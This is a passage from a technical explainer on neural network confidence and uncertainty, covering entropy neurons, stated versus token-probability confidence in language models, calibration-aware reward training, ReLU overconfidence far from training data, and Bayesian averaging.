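In the example above, the entropy neuron would get an attribution of zero for every token, because the unembedding ignores the direction of its vector. But removing the neuron would raise the model's confidence from 90% back to 98%. The method misses this effect because it treats the divisor as a constant, but the neuron works by changing it.

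In *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) measured how much this simplification matters by comparing direct logit attribution with the actual effect of removing each attention head (a component that moves information between tokens). In GPT-2 Small, the average error was 49% of the average effect.

They then replaced the varying divisors in GPT-2 models with constants and trained the models a little further to recover from the change. The attribution error fell to zero because the divisor was now constant. Fixing the activity of the three strongest entropy neurons made the original GPT-2 Medium's predictions worse but had no effect on the altered version, which confirmed LayerNorm's role in how these neurons affect predictions.

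The altered GPT-2 Medium was also overconfident. Its average entropy was 2.53, compared with 2.86 for the original, and its calibration error was 3.4 percentage points, up from about 2. The change that made explanations exact therefore also made confidence less reliable. Disabling the entropy neurons probably doesn't explain all of the increase in overconfidence, which Baroni and colleagues consider too large for that.

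Entropy neurons can affect which answer a model gives, as well as its confidence. *Context Copying Modulation* (2025) examined prompts that contradict what a model learned in training. Disabling entropy neurons changed whether the model answered from the prompt or from memory, and had a larger effect than disabling random neurons.

Post-training, the stage that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant, is known to change a model's confidence. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) found that the entropy neurons were nearly the same before and after this stage, and concluded that they can't explain the change. But it compared the neurons' output weights, which doesn't rule out that the same neurons are more or less active after post-training.

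### Three ways to read the confidence of an answer

Entropy neurons affect how sure a model is of the next token, but a user wants to know whether the whole answer is right. A model may hesitate between "big" and "large" without any doubt about the facts. Researchers use three main measures of confidence in an answer:

- **Token probability** combines the probabilities of the answer's tokens, often as a geometric mean. If an answer has two tokens with probabilities of 90% and 40%, its score is √(0.9 × 0.4), or 60%.
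- **Stated confidence** is a percentage or a phrase that the model writes when someone asks how sure it is.
- **Sampling agreement** is the share of repeated attempts that give the same answer. If seven out of ten attempts give "Canberra", the score is 70%.

According to *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026), a model's token probabilities can be well calibrated while its stated confidence is poorly calibrated, or the reverse.

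Researchers also can't easily say which measure is better, because the result depends on how they measure. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, tested five open models on four sets of questions. They kept each answer and its stated confidence fixed, and calculated the answer's token probability in different contexts, including the bare question and the answer's original prompt, which had asked for a guess and the probability that it was correct.

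The average token probability was 15% after the bare question and 73% after the original prompt. The calibration error was about 31 points in both cases, but the probabilities were mostly too low after the bare question and too high after the original prompt. Stated confidence had a calibration error of 43 points.

The context also changed which measure did better. Stated confidence ranked right answers above wrong ones with an AUROC of 70%, while token probability scored 57% after the bare question and 76% after the original prompt. In 8 of the 20 combinations, changing the context clearly reversed which measure was better calibrated. A claim that one measure beats another is therefore hard to interpret without the exact prompt.

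*Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that small models, with 3 to 9 billion parameters, state near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time when simply asked for a percentage, whether or not they are right. The entropy of their token probabilities separates right answers from wrong ones much better than the stated percentages do.

Sampling agreement needs no access to the model's probabilities, but it takes several times as much computing and cannot detect an error that the model repeats on every attempt. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) concludes that better prompts alone do not reliably remove overconfidence from stated percentages, but that combining better prompts with repeated sampling can help.

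### Where the stated percentage comes from

A model's stated percentage might be a report of its token probabilities, a fresh judgement made when the user asks, or just a number that often follows such a request. Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues investigated this in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* (2026), mainly using Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google. They gave the model a trivia question and its own answer, then asked it to rate its confidence.

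Much of the information behind the rating was already present at the line break just after the answer. The network processes text from left to right, so its activity at that point cannot depend on the later request for a rating. When the researchers copied this activity from a low-confidence question into a high-confidence one, the stated confidence fell, although the question and answer stayed the same. Preventing the network from using the question and answer directly when it produced the rating made little difference.

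The rating also reflected more than the token probabilities. Six measures of those probabilities together explained 10% of the variation in stated confidence, while the activity at a single position after the answer explained 38%. Entropy neurons act on token probabilities, so they probably account for little of a model's stated confidence.

But a separate evaluation isn't necessarily more accurate. Gemma's stated confidence had an AUROC of 71%, compared with 75% for the average log-probability of the answer's tokens.

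Other work suggests that models contain useful information about their errors that their stated confidence doesn't reflect. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* cites a finding by Miao and Ungar that the signals for calibration and stated confidence lie at right angles in a model's residual stream, so one can change without the other. *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models* (2026) identifies a small set of "value neurons" whose activity predicts, before the model writes anything, whether it will answer correctly. Across four small models and two sets of questions, this activity was a better predictor on average than either stated confidence or token probability. Reading such a signal requires access to the network, so it isn't available to a user who sees only the text.

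### Does written reasoning show the doubt?

Unlike a feature attribution, a model-written explanation could in principle show how strong the evidence is, for instance by labeling a step as a guess. Steyvers and colleagues have studied how such text affects readers, but its value as a measure of confidence depends on whether the expressions of doubt coincide with the errors.

In *Quantifying Uncertainty in Natural Language Explanations of Large Language Models*, Tanneru, Agarwal and Lakkaraju (2024) asked three older OpenAI models (InstructGPT, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4) for two kinds of explanation: a list of the important words in the question and a step-by-step chain of reasoning. They also had the models state their confidence in each explanation.

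The average stated confidence was 94.46%, and it was often 100%. In one example, Jake has 17 peaches, 11 fewer than Steven, and the model correctly answers that Steven has 28. But its explanation assigns 60% of the importance to the word "peaches", divides the rest between the two names, and assigns none to the numbers 17 and 11. The stated confidence in this explanation is 100%.

Tanneru and colleagues also measured how stable the explanations were. They either asked each question in ten paraphrases or sampled five responses to the same wording, then compared the new explanations with the original. For chains of reasoning, a second model checked whether each step in one chain had a match in the other. Agreement is the fraction of steps in both chains that have a match. For example, if two of the three steps in one chain and both steps in the other have a match, the agreement is 4/5.

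Agreement was higher on average when the answer was correct. It also tended to be higher when the explanation was more faithful, meaning that it better reflected how the model reached its answer. For chains of reasoning, the researchers tested faithfulness by cutting the chain short and checking whether the answer changed. This test gave one score per question set, so it can't show which individual explanations were faithful. The study is small, with 100 questions from each of five sets, and today's models are far stronger. Its method still applies to them because it needs only a model's text output.

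Reasoning models write out their reasoning before they answer, which can make token probabilities a misleading measure of confidence. Damani, Puri and colleagues point out in *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) that such a model usually states an answer within its reasoning. If the reasoning ends with "so the total is 28", the model will almost certainly give "28" as its final answer, however doubtful the earlier steps were.

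It is less clear whether the written reasoning reflects the model's internal estimate. Kumaran and colleagues told Gemma not to write any reasoning in their main experiments. They repeated several of these experiments with Magistral Small, a reasoning model, and again found information about confidence in the network's activity just after the answer. This information was also spread across the tokens of the reasoning, but they did not test whether the words expressed the same degree of doubt.

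### Rewarding honest confidence

Developers usually train reasoning models by reinforcement learning, in which a model generates many answers and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. The standard reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. A lucky guess therefore gets the same reward as a well-founded answer, and the reward does not penalize overconfidence.

Damani and colleagues changed the reward. In their method, RLCR, the model reasons, answers and then states a confidence $q$. If $z$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

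$R = z - (q - z)^2$

The squared term is the Brier score, which penalises confidence in wrong answers and doubt about right ones. If an answer has a 60% chance of being correct, stating 100% confidence gives an average reward of 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2, while stating 60% gives 0.6 − 0.24 = 0.36. In general, if the chance of being correct is $p$, the model maximises its average reward by stating $q = p$, which gives $p^2$. Since $p^2$ increases with $p$, the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right.

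Other penalties can favor wrong answers or overstated confidence. The logarithmic score also rewards honest confidence, but a model trained with it could get a higher reward by giving a deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence (a reward of 0) than by giving an answer with a 50% chance of being right (an average of −0.19). If the penalty were the gap between $q$ and $z$, a model with a 60% chance of being right would get the highest average reward by stating 100% confidence. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) notes that some recently proposed rewards do not guarantee that honest confidence gets the highest reward.

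Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, an open model, on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which require information from several paragraphs. They removed some of the necessary paragraphs so that the model would often lack evidence. They then tested it on similar questions and on six other sets, including mathematics, science and obscure facts:

| Measure of confidence | Calibration error, familiar task | Calibration error, other tasks | AUROC, familiar task | AUROC, other tasks |
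|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated, before training | 53 points | 40 points | 54% | 54% |
| Stated, after standard training | 37 points | 46 points | 50% | 50% |
| Token probability, after standard training | 36 points | 42 points | 72% | 60% |
| Separate classifier, after standard training | 7 points | 24 points | 66% | 58% |
| Stated, after RLCR | 3 points | 21 points | 69% | 68% |

RLCR was about as accurate as standard training, scoring 62.1% against 63.0% on the familiar task and slightly higher on the other tasks. On those other tasks, standard training made the model's stated confidence worse than it was before any training. RLCR improved it greatly, but the error in stated confidence still rose from 3 points on familiar questions to 21 on unfamiliar ones.

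Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) found in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* that such training falls short partly because models almost always state high confidence before it begins. In three models they tested, fewer than 5% of responses stated a confidence below 50%. Reinforcement learning can reward only responses a model produces, so a model that almost never writes "30%" has almost no chance to learn when 30% would be right. After RLCR training, Qwen3-8B was 39.1% less accurate on one set of mathematics problems than on an easier set, but its average confidence was only 9.7% lower.

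Their remedy, CalibSFT, adds a training stage before reinforcement learning, using examples with a wide range of confidence levels. The researchers sample 50 answers to each question and set a target for each answer halfway between the success rate on that question and the answer's own score, which is 100% if it is right and 0% if it is wrong. If 30 of the 50 are right, the target is 80% for a right answer and 30% for a wrong one. The model learns to state these targets, but it learns to imitate the reasoning only from the right answers.

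Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on mathematics and tested it on eight sets of mathematics problems and eight sets of other tasks. With RLCR alone, the calibration error was 14 points on mathematics and 31 on the other tasks. Adding CalibSFT reduced these to 9 and 18. They also combined CalibSFT with four other reinforcement learning methods. All five combinations had errors of 17 to 19 points on the other tasks, where the model answered about 45% of questions correctly.

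CalibSFT without reinforcement learning reduced the calibration error on those tasks from 47 to 25 points, so the stated percentages were closer to the model's actual accuracy on average. But AUROC, which measures how well those percentages separate right answers from wrong ones, fell from 66% to 61%.

"Unfamiliar" in these tests means only that the confidence training did not include that kind of question. The text the models learned from earlier probably contained similar questions, so a truly new kind of input could be harder still.

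## Why can a network be certain about inputs unlike its training data?

A classifier gives an answer to every input, including inputs far from its training data. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves that a common type of network approaches 100% confidence as an input moves farther from the training data in almost any direction.

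The theorem covers ReLU networks. A ReLU, or rectified linear unit, leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. Many image classifiers consist of layers that only multiply and add, with ReLUs in between.

### How confidence grows with distance

The proof multiplies all the numbers in an input by the same factor, $\alpha$. As $\alpha$ grows, the input moves away from the data along a ray, a straight line that starts at zero and never ends.

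1. For any given input, each ReLU is either on (passing a positive number) or off (giving zero). As long as no unit switches, the whole network only multiplies and adds, so the logits are $f(x) = Vx + a$, where the matrix $V$ has one row for each label. A network has finitely many on-off patterns, and these divide the space of inputs into finitely many regions, each with its own $V$ and $a$.
2. Each region is convex, which means that a straight line between two of its points never leaves it. A ray that has left a region therefore cannot return. Since there are finitely many regions, the ray must eventually enter one that it never leaves.
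3. In that last region, the gap between the logits of labels $k$ and $j$ is $\alpha\,(v_k - v_j)\cdot x + (a_k - a_j)$, where $v_k$ and $v_j$ are rows of $V$. Only $\alpha$ changes along the ray, so the leading label's gap over every other label grows without limit.
4. Softmax depends only on these gaps, so the leading label's probability approaches 1.

The theorem requires that no two rows of $V$ are identical in any region. If two labels had the same row, their logits would rise together, and neither label's probability could approach 100%. Hein and colleagues find it hard to imagine this happening in a normally trained network unless its output is constant. The word "almost" in the theorem excludes only rays along which the leading labels tie exactly.

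Suppose a two-label classifier has a logit gap of $0.6x$ at distance $x$ in the last region. Its confidence is $1/(1+e^{-0.6x})$, which is 65% at $x = 1$, 95% at $x = 5$ and above 99.99% at $x = 20$. If all the training data lie within a distance of 5, no data support the increase in confidence beyond that point, which comes from extending the logit gap in a straight line.

### The gradient map stays the same

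The proof by Hein and colleagues has a consequence for gradient maps, although they did not discuss explanations. The logits are linear within each region, so their gradient is constant there. Once the ray enters its last region, a gradient map of the logit gap stays the same at every distance, while confidence rises towards 100%.

For example, suppose the gap is $0.5x_1 + 0.1x_2$ and both features equal $x$, which gives the $0.6x$ above. The gradient map assigns 0.5 to the first feature and 0.1 to the second, whether confidence is 65% or above 99.99%. Integrated gradients with a baseline of zero assigns them $0.5x$ and $0.1x$. These contributions grow with $x$, but the first stays five times the second.

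A gradient map of the probability fades as confidence rises. Both of its values shrink by the same factor, about 37,000, between $x = 1$ and $x = 20$, so the maps at those two points are identical after rescaling.

### Why temperature scaling does not help

Dividing the logits by a constant temperature does not stop the gap between them from growing without limit. With a temperature of 2, the classifier in the example reaches 95% confidence at $x = 10$ instead of $x = 5$, and passes 99.99% at $x = 40$ instead of $x = 20$.

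A much higher temperature would make confidence too low on familiar inputs. A temperature of 20 would lower confidence at $x = 20$ to 65%, but it would also lower confidence at $x = 5$ from 95% to 54%. Even then, confidence would exceed 99.99% at $x = 400$. With two labels, temperature scaling also doesn't change how inputs rank by confidence, so no confidence threshold could separate familiar from unfamiliar inputs any better than before. Hein and colleagues conclude that the architecture causes the problem.

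Other architectures behave differently. A radial basis function (RBF) network compares an input with stored training examples $x_l$ and computes the logit for label $k$ as

$f_k(x) = \sum_l \alpha_{kl}\, e^{-\gamma \lVert x - x_l \rVert^2}$

Each term shrinks toward zero as the input moves away from the example $x_l$, at a rate set by $\gamma$. Far from all the examples, every logit is close to zero, so softmax gives all labels nearly the same probability.

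Hein and colleagues also calculated how far is far enough. With $K$ labels, every probability is within $\epsilon$ of $1/K$ if the distance $r$ to the nearest training example satisfies

$r^2 \geq \frac{1}{\gamma} \ln\left(\frac{A}{\ln(1 + K\epsilon)}\right)$

Here $A$ is the largest total difference between the weights $\alpha_{kl}$ of any two labels. With two labels, $\gamma = 1$ and $A = 10$, confidence is at most 51% for any input more than 2.5 units from the nearest example. Hein and colleagues called finding a class of neural networks with a similar guarantee a very important open problem. Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig later proposed a Bayesian fix for ReLU networks.

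### Several networks can level off together

Training several networks and measuring how much they disagree can also fail to identify unfamiliar inputs. Ulmer and Cinà proved this in *Know Your Limits* (2021) for such groups of networks, called deep ensembles, and for Monte Carlo dropout, which runs one network many times with different units switched off at random.

Increasing a single feature can move an input away from the training data. This can realistically happen in tables of medical measurements. For example, if a network was trained on blood glucose in millimoles per litre and a clinic sends milligrams per decilitre, every value is about 18 times too large.

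Ulmer and Cinà considered four measures of uncertainty:

- the highest probability of any label
- the variance of each label's probability between networks, averaged over the labels
- the entropy of the average prediction
- mutual information, which is the entropy of the average prediction minus the average entropy of the separate predictions, and measures disagreement.

As the feature grows, each network's input eventually enters a region and stays there, as in Hein and colleagues' proof. If that region's $V$ has no zero entries, the feature affects every logit, and each logit goes to plus or minus infinity. Softmax then saturates, so each network's prediction approaches a fixed set of probabilities. The four measures are calculated from these predictions, so they also approach fixed values.

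These values aren't necessarily low. Suppose four of five networks approach 100% for "collapsed lung" and the fifth approaches 100% for "normal". The average prediction then approaches 80% "collapsed lung" and 20% "normal", and both its entropy and the mutual information approach 0.50 nats. If all five networks approach 100% for the same label, both measures approach zero. In either case, the measures level off, so they soon show no more uncertainty for a glucose value 1,000 times too large than for one 100 times too large.

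The condition on $V$ can fail, for example where a decision boundary runs parallel to the feature's axis. In one of Ulmer and Cinà's experiments on artificial data with two features, $V$ had a zero entry at about 6% of the plotted points. Ulmer and Cinà also found that an ensemble whose training encouraged its members to differ had fewer large areas of constant uncertainty than an ordinary ensemble. So ensembles can sometimes detect distant inputs, but the theorem is a reason not to rely on them for this.

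### Images have a limited range

Hein and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem does not directly apply to images, because it requires inputs that can grow without limit and pixel values have a maximum. To test how much that maximum helps prevent overconfidence, they multiplied the pixel values of random-noise images until a network was 99.9% confident. The median factor was 1.5 for a network trained on handwritten digits and 8.1 for one trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories.

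Most of the resulting images were invalid because their pixel values were too large. But when the researchers moved those values back into the valid range, the networks still gave more than 95% confidence to at least 98.7% of these meaningless images.

Ordinary unfamiliar images had a weaker effect. Hein and colleagues measured the average confidence of a CIFAR-10 network before and after changing its training. In their method, called ACET, half of the training images are noise. The program searches near each noise image for a version that makes the network more confident, then trains the network to give all labels equal probability on it:

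| Images | Ordinary training | ACET |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (familiar) | 95% | 95% |
| House numbers | 80% | 26% |
| CIFAR-100 (photographs in other categories) | 76% | 76% |
| Noise | 83% | 10% |
| Noise altered to raise confidence | 100% | 11% |

ACET nearly eliminated overconfidence on noise without making the network less accurate on familiar images. But it made no difference for photographs in other categories, which look much more like the training data. The theorem also still applied, and multiplying noise by a median factor of 45 produced 99.9% confidence.

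### Normalisation layers limit the logits

Transformers, the networks behind most language models and many recent image classifiers, don't satisfy the theorem's main assumption. They contain LayerNorm, the operation that entropy neurons rely on. LayerNorm gives a vector of $d$ numbers a length of about $\sqrt{d}$ (*Purge-Gate*, 2025), so the network isn't linear within regions and its features don't keep growing with the input.

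*Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation* (Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne, 2025) proved that a single LayerNorm anywhere in a network keeps its expected output bounded for every input. The proof applies to infinitely wide networks that predict a number instead of a label. In experiments with small ReLU networks, outputs continued in a straight line outside the training data without LayerNorm, but soon levelled off with it.

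The guarantee depends on how training works. Ziomek and colleagues also proved that some networks with LayerNorm have settings that fit the training data well but still let outputs grow without limit. Their theory implies that standard training avoids such settings.

A bounded logit gap can still be large. Suppose the last LayerNorm outputs 768 numbers, as in GPT-2 Small, forming a vector of length about 28. If the weights for two labels differ by a vector of length 0.5, the logit gap between them can be as high as 14, which corresponds to 99.9999% confidence. With LayerNorm, confidence therefore no longer has to approach 100%, but it can still come very close.

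Many transformers also replace ReLU with GELU, a smooth function with nearly the same shape. Ulmer and Cinà left open whether their results extend to it. In *Exactness at Inference*, Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026) trained 15 small GELU networks without normalisation to compute $x^2$ for inputs between −3 and 3. The outputs of 14 networks grew without limit as inputs moved further outside that range in either direction. These networks had one input and predicted a number, but the result suggests that using GELU alone would not remove the problem.

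### Why softmax confidence often falls anyway

Despite these problems, softmax confidence detects many unfamiliar inputs. *Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty* (Pearce, Brintrup and Zhu, 2021) reports AUROC scores from 75% to 99% on common image benchmarks. Methods designed to capture uncertainty typically add only 1 to 5 points.

One explanation starts with the list of features $z$ that a network computes just before its logits. Training makes these features respond to patterns that distinguish the known classes. An unfamiliar image usually lacks those patterns, so its features are weaker or appear in unusual combinations. Training also spaces the labels' weight vectors evenly, which leaves regions between the classes where confidence is low.

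Pearce and colleagues combine these observations in a simplified formula for confidence with $K$ labels:

$p = \frac{1}{1 + (K-1)\,e^{-\lVert z \rVert\,(1/(K-1) + c)}}$

The length $\lVert z \rVert$ measures the strength of the features, and $c$ is the cosine of the angle between $z$ and the nearest label's weight vector. A familiar image in a ten-label classifier might have a length of 10 and a cosine of 0.9, which gives 99.96% confidence. If the length falls to 5, confidence falls to 95%. If the cosine also falls to 0.5, confidence falls to 70%.

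Pearce and colleagues tested whether networks filter inputs in this way by training one on handwritten digits of 9 by 9 black or white pixels and giving it about 100 million random patterns. The patterns with the highest confidence looked noisy but contained shapes resembling digits. The researchers argue that diagrams with two features are misleading because they leave a network almost nothing to filter, and because the easiest way to create an outlier in them is to magnify a familiar input.

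The researchers also estimated how much different causes contribute to the failures of softmax confidence. For the network ResNet18, the entropy of the softmax probabilities had an AUROC of 88.4%, averaged over five training sets. Of the 11.6 points separating this from a perfect score, they attributed 4.2 to extrapolation and ambiguous training images, and 7.4 to feature overlap. Feature overlap occurs when a network computes nearly the same features for a familiar image and an unfamiliar one, for example because it mistakes an ankle boot for a digit. No detector that uses only those features can separate the two images. The division is approximate because it assumes that the researchers' statistical model of the features was accurate.

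Starting from a network trained on ImageNet raised the AUROC to 99.5%. But each test used images unrelated to the training data, such as flowers shown to a classifier of satellite photographs. When the unfamiliar images resembled the training data, as in Gutbrod and colleagues' medical benchmarks, softmax confidence did little better than chance.

In *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) found that as images or texts became less like the training data, predictions moved on average towards the best guess a network could make without seeing the input. This happened in both convolutional networks and transformers. For a classifier, this guess is the frequency of each label in the training data. Kang and colleagues explain that when features are weak, the network's built-in constants determine the output, and these constants approximate the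 label frequencies.

This tendency is reassuring only if the training labels are balanced. If 90% of a hospital's training scans were normal, the network's prediction would move towards "normal, 90%" on a scan very unlike them. Kang and colleagues also found exceptions to the tendency, including adversarial inputs, which someone has altered to mislead the network.

### Measurements on recent networks

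A network's average confidence can fall while many of its individual predictions remain confident. *Optimal Transport-Induced Samples against Out-of-Distribution Overconfidence* (2026) reports that standard networks still have a long tail of overconfident predictions on images clearly outside the training distribution.

Confidence on familiar images is also often close to 100%. *ADS-C* (2026) measured a median confidence above 99.999% for a network on CIFAR-10. An unfamiliar image could therefore get 99.9% and still rank below most familiar ones. A detector might flag it, but a person who saw the score would see no reason to doubt the prediction.

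Larger networks still have this problem. Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues (2026), in *Fi-ImageNet-1k*, collected 655 photographs that carried ImageNet labels but showed something outside its 1,000 categories, such as a tropical fish labelled "electric ray". They tested eight classifiers, using a confidence threshold that 95% of familiar images passed. Between 70.5% and 85.8% of the unfamiliar photographs also passed. The largest classifier, DINOv3-7B, accepted 80.2%, the second-highest rate after the much older ResNet50. These photographs are unusually hard because human labellers had originally accepted them as members of the known categories.

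A new scanner can make a network's predictions less reliable even when the labels still apply. In the chest X-ray study by Zhang and colleagues, the network that was better at ranking collapsed lungs above other cases at the training hospital was the worse of the two at the new hospital. *Distilling Pathology Foundation Models for Mitotic Figure Classification* (2026) cites work by Thiringer and colleagues on microscope slides rescanned with a second machine. On the new scans, large pathology models ranked the cases about as well as before, but their probabilities shifted. The same paper notes that this shift changes the sensitivity at a fixed threshold, so a laboratory that keeps its old threshold would detect a different share of the cases it is looking for.

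## How does probability theory represent what a model does not know?

Training a neural network normally produces one setting of its parameters that fits the training data well. Other settings may fit equally well but give different answers on unfamiliar inputs. Bayesian probability theory assigns a probability to each setting and averages their predictions, weighted by those probabilities. The average is less confident on inputs where the settings disagree.

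### Averaging over the settings that fit

The calculation has three ingredients:

- **The prior**, $p(w)$, is the probability of each parameter setting $w$ before training.
- **The likelihood**, $p(D \mid w)$, is the probability that setting $w$ gives to the labels in the training data $D$.
- **The posterior**, $p(w \mid D)$, is the probability of each setting after training.

Bayes' rule combines the prior and the likelihood into the posterior:

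$p(w \mid D) = \frac{p(D \mid w)\,p(w)}{p(D)}$

The denominator only makes the probabilities sum to one. For a new input $x$, the posterior predictive distribution is then

$p(y \mid x, D) = \int p(y \mid x, w)\,p(w \mid D)\,dw$

The integral is a weighted average. Each setting makes its own prediction, and its posterior probability determines how much that prediction counts.

Suppose only three settings are possible and the prior treats them equally. If the training labels are twice as probable under settings 1 and 2 as under setting 3, the posterior probabilities are 40%, 40% and 20%. The settings then give these probabilities of a collapsed lung for two new X-rays:

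| Setting | Posterior probability | Scan from a familiar machine | Scan from a new machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 98% | 98% |
| 2 | 40% | 98% | 10% |
| 3 | 20% | 93% | 60% |
| Weighted average | | 97% | 55% |

Ordinary training would pick setting 1 or 2, perhaps depending on its random starting point. For the new machine, the trained model would then give a probability of a collapsed lung of either 98% or 10%. The training scans cannot show which is right, and the average of 55% reflects that uncertainty.

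The posterior also depends on the amount of evidence, which a prediction function does not show. The two estate agents who fitted the same line to 10 and to 1,000 house sales therefore have different posteriors. With a very wide prior, their uncertainties are the same as before, about $32,000 and $3,000 for a house 40 square metres larger than average. Both figures are five times as high for a house 200 square metres larger than average, so the uncertainty grows as the house becomes less like those in the data.

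Gillis and Trappenberg (2026), in *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, note that the posterior narrows as data accumulate, and that epistemic uncertainty vanishes in the limit of infinite data. They add that researchers can calculate the posterior exactly only for the simplest networks.

### A Gaussian process far from its data

A Gaussian process, which assigns probabilities to functions directly, is a case where the average has an exact solution. Its prior includes a kernel, a formula for how strongly the function's values at two inputs are related. A common choice is

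$k(x, x') = e^{-(x - x')^2/2}$

Values at nearby inputs are then almost the same, and values at distant inputs are almost unrelated. Before any data arrive, the function's value at every input has mean 0 and variance 1.

Suppose there is one training example, a noise-free value of 2 at $x = 0$. The posterior mean is $2e^{-x^2/2}$ and the posterior variance is $1 - e^{-x^2}$:

| Distance from the example | Mean | Variance |
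|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 1.76 | 0.22 |
| 1 | 1.21 | 0.63 |
| 2 | 0.27 | 0.98 |
| 3 | 0.02 | 1.00 |

The function's value is certain at the example. With distance from the example, the variance rises back to the prior's value of 1 and the mean returns to 0. If the function's output is the log-odds of a collapsed lung, confidence far from the data is therefore 50%.

With more examples, the variance is still the prior variance minus an amount that depends on the kernel and on where the training examples are, but not on their labels. If the kernel is changed so that inputs three times as far apart are as closely related as before, the variance at a distance of 2 is only 0.36, so what counts as far away depends on the prior.

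The exact calculation is too slow for large datasets because the amount of computing it needs rises with the cube of the number of examples. Ten times as much data takes about 1,000 times as much computing.

### Splitting the uncertainty in two

An averaged prediction of 50% could mean that the scan is ambiguous or that the plausible networks disagree about it. The standard way to separate these cases uses entropy:

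$H[p(y \mid x, D)] = E_w\big[H[p(y \mid x, w)]\big] + I(y; w \mid x, D)$

The left side, the entropy of the averaged prediction, is the total uncertainty. The first term on the right, the average entropy of the separate predictions, represents aleatoric uncertainty. The last term, the mutual information, is the difference between the two and represents epistemic uncertainty. With base-2 logarithms, entropy is in bits, and a fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit.

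Suppose two networks both give a scan a 50% chance of showing a collapsed lung. Their average prediction is also 50%, which has an entropy of 1 bit. Each individual prediction also has an entropy of 1 bit, so all of the uncertainty is aleatoric.

If one network instead gives 95% and the other 5%, the average is still 50% and the total is still 1 bit. But each network's entropy is only 0.29 bits, so 0.29 bits of the total are aleatoric and the other 0.71 are epistemic. The averaged confidence alone can't distinguish the two cases.

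The distinction helps a hospital choose which scans to label when it can afford to have experts label only a few more. Mutual information measures how much the correct label would reveal, on average, about which network is right. It is 0 bits for the first scan and 0.71 bits for the second, so the second is the one to label. Gillis and Trappenberg warn that choosing scans by total entropy would use some of the experts' time on images that are simply noisy.

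For numerical predictions, variances take the place of entropies. If two networks predict blood pressures of 120 and 140, each with a variance of 25, the aleatoric part is the average variance, 25. The epistemic part is the variance of the two predictions around their mean, which is 100.

The entropy split can make disagreement look small. If the two networks assign the same answer probabilities of 70% and 30%, they still predict opposite answers, but 0.88 bits of the total uncertainty are aleatoric and only 0.12 are epistemic. Gillis and Trappenberg cite Wimmer and colleagues' criticism that mutual information underestimates epistemic uncertainty when predictions are spread out but distinct.

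One alternative averages the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much one distribution differs from another, over all pairs of networks. It gives 1.91 bits for the 95% and 5% pair and 0.24 bits for the 70% and 30% pair. This average has no upper limit, so a single network that gives some label a probability near zero can dominate the result. Gillis and Trappenberg also describe the split as a modelling convention, and researchers also dispute whether the split works on out-of-distribution inputs.

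### A Gaussian over the last layer

Hein and colleagues proved that a ReLU network's confidence approaches 100% far from its training data. In *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks*, Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020) found that Bayesian averaging over the last layer's weights alone is enough to keep confidence below 100%.

In a classifier with two labels, the last layer multiplies a list of features $\phi$ by a list of weights to produce the log-odds. Kristiadi and colleagues replaced the fixed weights with a Gaussian distribution that has mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$. The log-odds then have mean $\mu^\top\phi$ and variance $\phi^\top\Sigma\phi$. The averaged confidence is approximately $1/(1+e^{-|z|})$, where

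$z = \frac{\mu^\top\phi}{\sqrt{1 + \frac{\pi}{8}\,\phi^\top\Sigma\phi}}$

The denominator works like the temperature in temperature scaling, but it varies by input. It never changes the sign of the log-odds, so the predicted label and the accuracy stay the same.

Suppose there is one feature, $x$, and its weight has a mean of 2. Confidence then depends on the variance of the weight:

| Variance of the weight | Confidence at $x = 1$ | Confidence at $x = 10$ |
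|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary network) | 88% | nearly 100% |
| 1 | 84% | 96% |
| 16 | 68% | 69% |

For large $x$, the numerator and the denominator both grow in proportion to $x$, so their ratio levels off. Confidence can never exceed about 96% with a variance of 1, or 69% with a variance of 16. For any ReLU network with two labels, Kristiadi and colleagues proved that confidence along a ray approaches a limit no higher than

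$\sigma\!\left(\frac{\lVert\mu\rVert}{\sqrt{\frac{\pi}{8}\lambda_{min}}}\right)$

Here $\sigma(t) = 1/(1+e^{-t})$, and $\lambda_{min}$ is the smallest variance of the weights in any direction. The limit is always below 100%, but the theorem does not guarantee that it is near 50%.

Making the posterior wider lowers the limit, but it also lowers confidence near the data. Raising the variance from 1 to 16 reduces confidence at $x = 10$ from 96% to 69%, and at $x = 1$ from 84% to 68%. If the training data lie around $x = 1$, the wider posterior makes the classifier underconfident there. Confidence also still rises slightly with distance, so it can't be used to distinguish familiar inputs from distant ones. A network with many features can do better, because the variance can be small for features that the training data cover well and large for others.

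The experiments had the same trade-off. In one, the researchers trained a network to distinguish two easily confused categories of CIFAR-10 photographs, then gave it noise with pixel values multiplied by 100. The ordinary network's average confidence was 96% on the photographs and 99% on the noise. With a Gaussian over the last layer's weights, average confidence fell to 76% on the photographs and 51% on the noise. The AUROC for separating photographs from noise rose from 11% to 99.5%.

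That result is partly due to tuning, because the researchers chose the prior variance to give high confidence on held-back photographs and low confidence on noise images. The benefit was smaller on more ordinary unfamiliar images. When a ten-category CIFAR-10 network was tested on house numbers, average confidence fell from 63% to 46%, but AUROC rose only from 95.8% to 96.4%.

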